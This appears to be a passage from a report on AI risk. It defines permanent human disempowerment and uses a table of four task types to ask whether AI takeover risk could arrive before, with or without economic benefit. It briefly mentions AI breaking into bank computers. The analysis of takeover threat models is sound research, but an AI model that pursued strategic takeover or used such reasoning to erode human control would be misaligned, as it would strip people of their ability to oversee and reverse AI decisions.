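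*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way to get it back. People already delegate many decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. A country that let AI run its hospitals could still take them back if it had enough trained doctors and a legislature that could act without the AI's cooperation. Without enough doctors, it would struggle to run the hospitals even if it had the legal right to take them back.

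### The four combinations

Tasks differ in whether growth depends on them and in whether they require strategic agency, meaning agentic planning with strategic awareness and a long goal horizon. The benefits and risks could arrive together or far apart, depending on the order in which AI masters these tasks. The examples below are original to this report.

| | Example | If AI masters this work first |
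|---|---|---|
| **Bottleneck, no strategic agency** | Wiring new factories and power stations | Growth can rise before strategic AI arrives, but people start to lose bargaining power |
| **Bottleneck, strategic agency** | Deciding for ten years what a national energy company should build, as rivals and regulators respond | The risk of takeover can come first, because growth still has to wait for the electricians |
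| **Not a bottleneck, strategic agency** | Planning a political party's campaigns over several elections | The risk of takeover can come with almost no economic benefit |
| **Not a bottleneck, no strategic agency** | Photographing weddings, or breaking into a bank's computers | Growth changes little, and the danger depends on whether the skill can do serious harm |

The energy company is the most doubtful example, because a group of limited modules might be able to do the planning. If they can't, and people can't keep making such decisions without holding back growth, then growth could reach full speed only after companies had built strategic AI. The claim that benefits and risks come together would then be right about the last stage of automation, but it wouldn't cover the dangers that came earlier.

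The bank break-in is the most likely of these to come early. It happens entirely on a computer, it needs no goal beyond the bank's network, and companies are already training AI to write and test software. Wiring will probably come later because it needs capable robots. There is much less evidence about when AI will be able to plan well over many years for an energy company or a political party.

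These orders assume that developers automate different kinds of work separately. If they instead train one general model to control robots, write software and advise executives, a single improvement could bring it closer to doing all four kinds of work. Robots would still take years to build, but anyone with access to the model could use its software skills on the day it was released.
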